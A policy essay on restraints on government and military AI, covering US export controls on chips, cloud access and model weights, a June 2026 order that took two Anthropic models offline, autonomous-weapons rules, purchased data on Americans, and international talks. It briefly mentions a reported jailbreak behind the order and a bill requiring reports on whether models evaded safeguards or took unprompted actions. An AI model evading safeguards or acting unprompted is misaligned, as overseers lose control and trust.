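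Secret state programmes have a mixed safety record. In October 1957, a reactor at Windscale that made plutonium for Britain's bombs caught fire and spread radioactive material across the countryside. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full inquiry report, partly because he feared it would upset the nuclear cooperation that President Eisenhower had just agreed to restore. The public didn't see it until 1988. The US Navy, by contrast, has run reactors since the 1950s without a known reactor accident. The director of its programme serves an eight-year term and works for both the Navy and the Department of Energy, which makes it harder for an admiral to overrule safety decisions. A state AI laboratory could copy that arrangement.

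In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies and expects governments to gain influence through shareholdings, subsidies and companies' dependence on public contracts. The US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and in June 2026 Trump showed interest in similar stakes in AI developers. The Intel stake came without a board seat, but a company with the government as both shareholder and customer will still find it harder to refuse the Pentagon, which will then have less need to train its own model.

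## What export controls can restrain

A government that trains its own model no longer needs a developer's consent, but it still needs chips, and almost every country buys its best ones from abroad. An export control is a government's power to forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign persons or places. The United States relies heavily on this power to slow China's military AI, and in June 2026 also used it against an American developer.

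### How the American system works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check the item and destination against the list to see whether they need a licence. The bureau considers some applications on their merits and starts from a presumption of denial for others. Deliberately breaking the rules can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

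Other rules depend on the customer. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutes that need a licence for most American goods. The military end-user rules can require a licence for less sensitive goods if the exporter knows, or should know, that the armed forces of China or certain other countries will use them. Stricter rules apply to military intelligence agencies. A listed company may try to buy through an affiliate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) wrote a rule against this but suspended it until November 9, 2026, and can extend the suspension.

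The bureau can also privately tell a company that a particular transfer now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter needs no public notice or comment, so it can take effect the same day. In August 2022 the bureau used one to stop Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence, several weeks before it published general rules.

"Export" has a broad meaning here. A chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if the factory used American technology. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California can count as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

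### What is in force now

| Point of control | Rule in early December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Advanced chips need a licence for China, for Chinese companies abroad, and for five other countries | Smuggling and shell companies |
| Chip-making equipment | Advanced tools need a licence for China | Some older Dutch machines |
| Cloud access | Data centers need a licence to give Chinese companies a lot of computing power | Smaller amounts |
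| Model weights | No entry on the control list, but the bureau can write to a developer | Published weights |
| Technical help | Americans need a licence to help Chinese plants make advanced chips, or to support Chinese military intelligence | Most work on commercial AI models |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed the chip and cloud rules when it took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

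Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in a foreign data center. The new rule requires a licence above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about ten years on that many chips. A Chinese company can therefore still run a finished model abroad for its customers, but it can't train a frontier model there without a licence. The rule adds sites together only if they are linked, so the company could rent just under the threshold at several unlinked sites, but those sites couldn't easily share a training run.

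Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule won't have its full effect before mid-February. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Inspectors will have to watch this exemption closely, since chips used to recommend videos can also train a language model.

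The controls on equipment aim to stop China from making good chips itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended them to more chip-making tools. China can still buy some Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) also refers to earlier curbs on what "U.S. persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) can do, even when no American product is involved. When these curbs came out in October 2022, American engineers at several Chinese chip companies stopped work within days.

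### The short history of controls on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the rule, objects that it left out every model whose weights are public. But the government could hardly have done otherwise, because it can't license the transfer of a file that anyone can download.

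In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the entry for weights. The entry would have needed rewriting anyway, because most 2026 Claude models fell below the threshold by Kaplan's figures. It wouldn't have required a licence to send their weights to a foreign buyer.

A developer probably still needs a licence under the general rules to send closed weights to a company on the Entity List or to Chinese military intelligence. It doesn't need one for most other foreign customers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still reduce the risks of open models if they apply at the right "chokepoints". Chips are the obvious candidate because someone has to make and ship them.

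### Do chip controls slow China's models?

China has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on November 6, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China, but Epoch estimates that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

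Even so, 81,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. Huawei's chips would probably be less efficient, but even at half the efficiency, the run would take only ten weeks. The shortage wouldn't stop the Chinese state from training one large model for its armed forces. It mainly limits how many experiments Chinese developers can do beforehand and how many people can use the finished model.

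The gap in production is even wider than the gap in data centers. AI chips need very fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from almost 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios implies that Nvidia's total output of computing power is about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. Huawei is limited largely by China's trouble making advanced memory and processors, so the controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more in the long run than the controls on chips.

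Huawei's chips are still useful. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Running a finished model is easier than training one, but it is what most military users need. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them, and train on domestic ones at extra cost when they can't.

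The effect on the models themselves is harder to see. RAND's spring commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models within the year, while the United States would keep its lead in total computing power. The lead in computing power has lasted, and the best Chinese open models are still roughly three to eight months behind. Distillation may help explain why the lag is so small for a country with so few chips, along with better training methods and chips that Chinese companies rented or smuggled. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so supporters can say that the lag would have disappeared and critics that it would be the same. I can't confidently put a number on the delay, but a substantial shortage of chips has clearly not produced a comparably large gap in ability.

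The United States has also loosened the controls at times. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China, such as Nvidia's H200. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that a hypothetical three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. That would equal about 37 Horingers.

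The January conditions also exclude military customers, but an exporter would have trouble checking compliance after delivery. Small purchases can easily escape controls that keep a country from getting a million chips. The Chinese military laboratory that wanted DeepSeek for signals research asked for only sixteen H100s.

### Smuggling and Jensen Huang's testimony

On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and wrote that no company can stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

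Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire, who supports tight controls, points out that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers and no experience running data centers. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Nvidia reportedly put the company on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

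Huang didn't tell the senators how many chips had reached China, and without that number nobody can say how badly the controls have leaked. At about $40,000 a chip, the equivalent of Horinger would cost a little over $3 billion. So if Chinese developers used most of Megaspeed's chips, this one company could have made a noticeable difference to China's supply.

McGuire also says Chinese firms can get AI chips without smuggling, because the rules don't forbid selling the chips to them inside the United States. He expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year, including one that would keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months and another that would ban sales of the remaining advanced Dutch lithography machines.

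### The government that imposes the controls

Export controls restrain foreign states but not the state that imposes them. If the Pentagon used a model to map the friends and relatives of American protesters, it wouldn't break any export rules, because nothing would have left the country or reached a foreigner. The rules also include an exception for shipments to US government agencies and forces abroad, so an American commander can take a model to a base in Qatar on terms that a Qatari commander couldn't get.

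Congress can use export law to limit the president, for example by banning sales of Blackwell chips that the president might otherwise approve. But such a law covers only exports, so it doesn't affect how the American military uses its own chips.

But other countries' controls can restrain the United States. In December 2024 China banned exports to the American military of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory do much more damage, since American chip companies depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Both rely on the United States for their defense, so neither is likely to impose such controls.

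For people who worry about domestic surveillance, then, export controls are no substitute for a developer's ban or a statute. They may weaken one outside pressure on the government, because a state far ahead of its rivals has less reason to accept mutual limits.

### The order of June 12

A government can still use export controls against a developer in its own country. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two of its models: Claude Fable 5, released that week, and Mythos 5, a more powerful model available only to selected customers. Anthropic had to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and its own employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) explains that Anthropic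 could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

In a statement quoted in AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic said the letter didn't specify the security concern. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the order apparently came after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. *Transformer* found it hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked. Nothing made public so far shows that the order punished Anthropic for its two military bans.

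Two weeks later, Lutnick let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain*). On June 30, he wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 (quoted in Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, and it began restoring access on July 1.

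In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, describes the order as "unprecedented". Its legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. As a result, Canadians also lost access.

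The essay also questions whether using a model counts as an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and a user who types a question sees only the answer, not the weights. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that a user can distil a model from its answers, but under the existing rules, giving a foreigner in the United States ordinary compiled software isn't a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The order had a better basis for covering Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, since access to weights is probably a release.

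Legion Legaltech, a company, sued over the order on June 23, but the government withdrew the order a week later, before these questions were answered. A developer challenging such an order would also have fewer grounds than usual, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the bureau's decisions from the usual law on court review of agencies. The developer would have to show that the bureau had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

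An export order can therefore be a stronger threat than procurement-law penalties. Under those penalties, a developer would mostly lose government work, while this letter took two models away from every customer on the day it arrived. Emil Michael told The Information in October that export controls could keep AI companies in line, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

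The threat of export controls may restrain developers even without an order. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. An executive order from early June had set up a supposedly voluntary arrangement for the government to examine new models before release. Officials reportedly finished the details in August but kept them secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the public still doesn't know which models the arrangement covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

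The arrangement doesn't cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). So an American developer that keeps its weights private faces the most government control, while a foreign army can download Kimi K3 without needing permission.

### Whether denial makes other countries build their own

Five days after the June order, *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the order had strengthened calls abroad for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computers under a country's own control. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that allies may develop alternatives if American policy seems unpredictable. A column in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its models to others.

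These warnings are plausible, but it is too early to test them. The order lasted 18 days, and a new national programme needs about two years to produce a model. Governments that announce such programmes have other motives, including jobs and national pride, as Britain did with its bomb and India with its supercomputer.

Denying a country access to AI models is more likely to create new competitors than denying it access to chips. If the United States cuts an ally off from Claude but still sells it Nvidia chips, the ally has both a reason to build its own model and the means to do it. China also has a reason to build its own models, but chip controls make that slower and more expensive.

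The November rule gives five countries some of each experience. A Singaporean cloud company now needs an American licence to import advanced chips, while an American competitor in the same city doesn't. Singapore's government could reasonably conclude that it shouldn't depend on Washington, but Huawei can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. In the short run, a country in that position would probably adopt an open-weight model, and the best of those are Chinese. Stratfor similarly argues that restrictions on American models could help Chinese developers sell theirs abroad.

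### Developers' own bans on countries

Some developers refuse foreign customers whom the law would let them serve. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China or Russia, although no general American rule forbids selling chatbot access to an ordinary Chinese business. OpenAI began blocking Chinese traffic to its service for programmers in July 2024. Microsoft said at the time that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service.

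In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can't use Claude. Amodei has said cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue, more than the value of its Pentagon contract.

A country ban is easier to apply than a ban on a particular use, because a developer can check an address or a company register without reading anyone's prompts. But it works only with hosted access, and determined customers can get around it. Anthropic, for example, blamed Chinese developers for 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Like the government's controls, a country ban mostly makes access slower and more expensive.

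The Pentagon hasn't objected to these bans, though they rest on the same freedom to choose customers and terms that Anthropic claimed in its dispute with the department. Palmer Luckey's complaint about "corporatocracy" should apply to the bans too, since Anthropic went further than the law required and made a decision about US relations with China that no voter had approved.

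## What domestic law and international norms can restrain

Statutes and treaties bind a government no matter who built its model. But American law places few limits on the two uses Anthropic refused. Members of Congress proposed new limits in 2026, but none had become law by December 8. International rules are weaker still, mainly because the leading military powers won't accept binding ones.

### Directive 3000.09

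The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The latest public version appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves once activated. It doesn't ban any of them, but it requires realistic testing, a legal review, and designs that leave commanders and operators appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force.

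"Judgement" here is a weaker requirement than direct control. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person could assess the surroundings, decide to launch a weapon and then let it operate autonomously. Anthropic's ban is probably stricter, though that depends largely on whether a launch decision counts as human involvement in each attack.

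Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before the weapons go into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Emil Michael, who argued with Anthropic about autonomous weapons, is currently the under secretary for research and engineering, so most of these weapons need his approval before formal development.

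Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that protect bases and ships from sudden attacks. That exemption covers much of what Michael described in his drone and missile scenarios. For other weapons, any reviewing official can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review because of an urgent military need, but the waiver can't remove the legal review.

Congress has mostly asked for information. In three successive annual defense acts, it required the Pentagon to:

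- brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive
- report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed
- notify the committees within 30 days of granting a waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration

The waiver notice must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can attach a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to send a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. A more basic weakness is that the committees can't block a waiver or a revision unless Congress passes another law.

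On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave Hegseth until September 3 to update the directive and requires him to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to warn against a hurried rewrite that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The previous rewrite, in 2023, expanded the policy from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Hegseth could remove some limits in the next one without a vote in Congress.

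The directive also covers only weapon systems, so a language model that suggests targets to an officer can fall outside it, even if the officer accepts nearly every suggestion. CSIS would treat the whole chain of steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would extend the directive to software like Maven, where most of the military's use of commercial models for targeting happens.

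### Bought data about Americans

The law leaves a gap for purchased data because it mostly regulates how the government makes people hand over information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that buying the same kind of record from a data broker needs no warrant, because the broker sells it willingly, while the phone company in *Carpenter* was forced to hand it over.

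The older Stored Communications Act of 1986 has a similar gap. It stops phone and internet companies from simply giving customers' records to the government, but it doesn't cover a broker that collects locations from weather apps and games.

The Pentagon's own intelligence rules go further in the government's favour by defining "publicly available" information to include anything the public can get by subscription or purchase. Under that definition, records of the movements of millions of phones are publicly available if a company will sell them to anyone who pays.

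In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data and kept the data from American devices in a separate database. Its staff had received permission to search that database five times in two and a half years. This internal check was real, but officials had created it and could remove it. A model could run five searches in a few seconds, and that speed wouldn't change the warrant rules.

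The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, so a database of everyone who attended a protest could well be illegal. But the Act has exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement, and secrecy would again make it hard to sue.

In April 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it.

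That bill had no provisions on AI models, which is an advantage because a ban on buying the data would work the same way whether the agency analysed it with Claude, an open-weight model or one it had built itself. Inspectors would also find the ban easier to enforce than a limit on how agencies use AI, since a purchase leaves a contract and an invoice, while a question typed into a secret model may leave only a log that the agency controls. The ban wouldn't stop an agency from combining records it had collected in other ways.

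### The June 2026 bills

In June, several senators proposed bills on military AI. Two of the bills would regulate autonomous weapons without banning them.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on June 4. Before the Pentagon could field a weapon that can choose and attack targets without supervision, its testing director would have to certify that a human could still take responsibility for the use of force. Testers would first try to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon, and would test it again after any significant software update. The Pentagon would also keep a record of failures and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting, including cases in which the AI chose the wrong target but nobody fired.

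Kelly's bill has a large loophole. It requires weapons to let operators supervise them and stop an attack, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer that left out the radio link could argue that supervision wasn't appropriate for its design. The bill also explicitly allows systems that intercept incoming threats, provided human supervision remains part of the design. This addresses Michael's objection about missile defence better than Anthropic's flat ban does.

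Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, followed on June 8 and is stricter. It covers weapons that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets as well as those that attack by themselves. The Pentagon would have to name a commander accountable for each attack "or class of engagements", however much the AI contributed. Each weapon would have limits on time, area and targets that it couldn't expand without human permission.

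Two of Schiff's provisions would make a practical difference. One would bar an unmanned weapon from choosing new targets after losing contact with its operators, though armies want autonomy on board largely because enemies jam radio links. The other ties the Pentagon's duties to its AI ethics principles as they stood on January 1, 2025, so Hegseth couldn't loosen the duties by rewriting the principles. But the bill's phrase "class of engagements" might allow one commander to approve hundreds of attacks in advance.

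### The defense authorisation act for 2027

Most standalone bills never get a vote, so senators tried to add their limits to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Senator Kelly got language on human responsibility into the Senate version, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

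The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10. Its AI provisions mostly follow a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the main ones:

- Operators must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and take manual control.
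- The weapon must keep records of how it selected targets.
- The directive's review process becomes law, with detailed testing requirements.
- The Pentagon may not use AI or autonomous systems for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft supports military AI more than this list suggests. The committee endorsed lethal autonomous weapons in general and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The draft's protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in other Democrats' proposals, so it did more to address Anthropic's first concern than its second.

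Enforcement would depend heavily on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department wanted to cut by two-thirds. Basumallik and colleagues observe that the draft doesn't directly address the directive's waiver process, so the deputy secretary might still be able to waive the review.

The House version gives the Pentagon much more freedom. It would require a new policy on autonomous weapons within a year, with procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. It is broader than the Senate's in one respect. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the policy would also have to cover AI that supports or materially influences decisions about using force, including software for planning and developing targets. The House Armed Services Committee's draft also includes a section on a "Rapid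 Deployment Framework" for AI models.

The bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked it on July 14 over the administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The House passed its version on July 22. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. Both chambers published versions that day and still had differences to settle, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

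Neither chamber had passed a final act by then, so the June provisions show only what each committee was willing to propose. Congress also wants more autonomous weapons. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on standards for autonomous defences against small drones and on how much autonomy crewless ships must have.

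### Rules for contractors and rules for the Pentagon

The October bill on commercial frontier models instead regulates the suppliers. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand called it the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It covers companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million and meet some other conditions.

As Vincent describes it, these companies would tell the Pentagon who can access their models' weights, how they protect them, and whether the models have evaded safeguards or taken unprompted actions. They would confirm this information at least every 90 days. They would report national security incidents, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days.

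The reporting provisions Vincent describes would help the Pentagon more than they would restrain it. They would give an official who feared hidden changes to a model a milder option than a supply-chain-risk designation. The reports would go to the Pentagon, and none of these provisions limits what the Pentagon may do with a model. If the government's own staff built a model, there would be no contractor to report on it.

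The 2026 authorisation act, which Congress passed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to create a standard way to assess its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year, so a secret targeting tool with 50 users might escape the assessment. The act also lets the Pentagon decide what counts as good performance. A committee of senior officials must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, on policy for more advanced AI, including safeguards against misuse.

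In a June letter to the two armed services committees, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, warned that contractors, technology companies and executive officials would make the rules if Congress didn't pass a law. That is still a fair description, because Congress has required many reports but hasn't decided by statute how much of a decision to kill someone a machine may make.

### Europe's exclusions

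Europe has much stricter AI laws than the United States, but they exempt military use. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems that companies supply, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its drafters had limited power to regulate these uses because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

The word "exclusively" matters for companies that sell to both the public and the military. Mistral must follow the Act's rules for the general-purpose models it offers to the public, even if the French army also buys them. If it trained a separate version only for the army, that version would fall outside the Act. The Act therefore applies less as a government's model diverges from commercial ones.

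The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Non-members such as the United States and Israel have also signed it. But the treaty excludes national defence completely. Countries that join also don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

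The older European Convention on Human Rights has no such general exclusion. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's system for intercepting communications in bulk violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body approved the interception beforehand. The court accepted that a state may intercept in bulk if it has proper safeguards. Its reasoning would apply equally whether a state or a company built the model. But the case took eight years, and the applicants brought it only after Edward Snowden's leaks.

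### What states have agreed internationally

The ordinary law of war applies to AI. A commander may not target civilians or cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, whatever software the staff uses. States have agreed on much less about AI in particular.

| Agreement | Who accepted it | What they accepted | How others would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
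| Weapons reviews under Additional Protocol I (1977) | More than 170 states, but not the US; binding | To check whether a new weapon would be illegal | They usually wouldn't, because states keep reviews secret |
| US-led political declaration (2023) | Nearly 60 states; not binding | Legal reviews, testing, training, and the ability to switch systems off | States would have to disclose it themselves |
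| A Coruña declaration (February 2026) | 35 states, but not the US or China; not binding | Human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing | The same |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies; not binding | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | The country or company would have to report it |
| UN weapons conference (November 2026) | The parties to a convention with 128 members | To work on "an instrument" about autonomous weapons | There is no new rule to break yet |

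The duty to review weapons is the only binding rule in the table that already covers AI. Article 36 of the protocol applies to any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and the United States reviews its own weapons as a matter of policy. But only a minority of states are known to review weapons regularly. States also have to decide whether a language model that drafts target lists counts as a means of warfare, and whether each new version needs another review. If the Pentagon gets a new model every month, it will struggle to finish a thorough legal review of each one.

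A government's position on military AI can change quickly. The United States launched a declaration on military AI in 2023 and persuaded allies to join, but it declined to sign a similarly mild document at a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

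Even the 2023 text became weaker as it gained supporters. The first version, from February, called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed in November left this out. China and Russia didn't endorse either version.

The Paris Call is about AI safety and security in general. According to The Next Web, it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A signatory could therefore let outsiders test its commercial models while exempting a military one, and reasonably say that testing the military one wasn't "appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, along with France and Canada, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

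### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

Supporters of a treaty hoped for a breakthrough at the review conference in Geneva that began on November 16, 2026. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes in detail how the proposal shrank. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put its main parts in brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed on. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand, and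 later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The conference agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus, without deciding what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

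Løvold clearly wanted a treaty, but other observers describe the outcome similarly. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the members couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. Løvold's account of the last night is mostly about Russia, so it's harder to tell how firmly the Americans would have resisted alone.

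States that want a ban can now pursue one elsewhere. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A group of willing states could write its own treaty, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Such a treaty would bind only its members, who could leave. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. If the main military powers never joined a ban, a member that felt threatened would probably face the same pressure to leave.

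### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

Cold War arms control worked partly because missiles are large. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines. A country that wanted to cheat had to hide factories, fuel and trucks, and it needed years to build a useful number of missiles.

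A drone may need only a changed software setting to switch from waiting for an operator to approve a target to attacking without approval, and it looks the same from outside in either mode. An inspector who examined its software would learn little about what the owner installed the next day, and copying the new software to a thousand drones might take an afternoon.

Inspectors also can't tell how a large model will behave by examining its weights. They would have to test it, and the country under inspection could supply a less dangerous version. Few governments would allow foreigners to test the real model, because the tests would expose its weaknesses and anyone given a copy of the weights would have the model itself.

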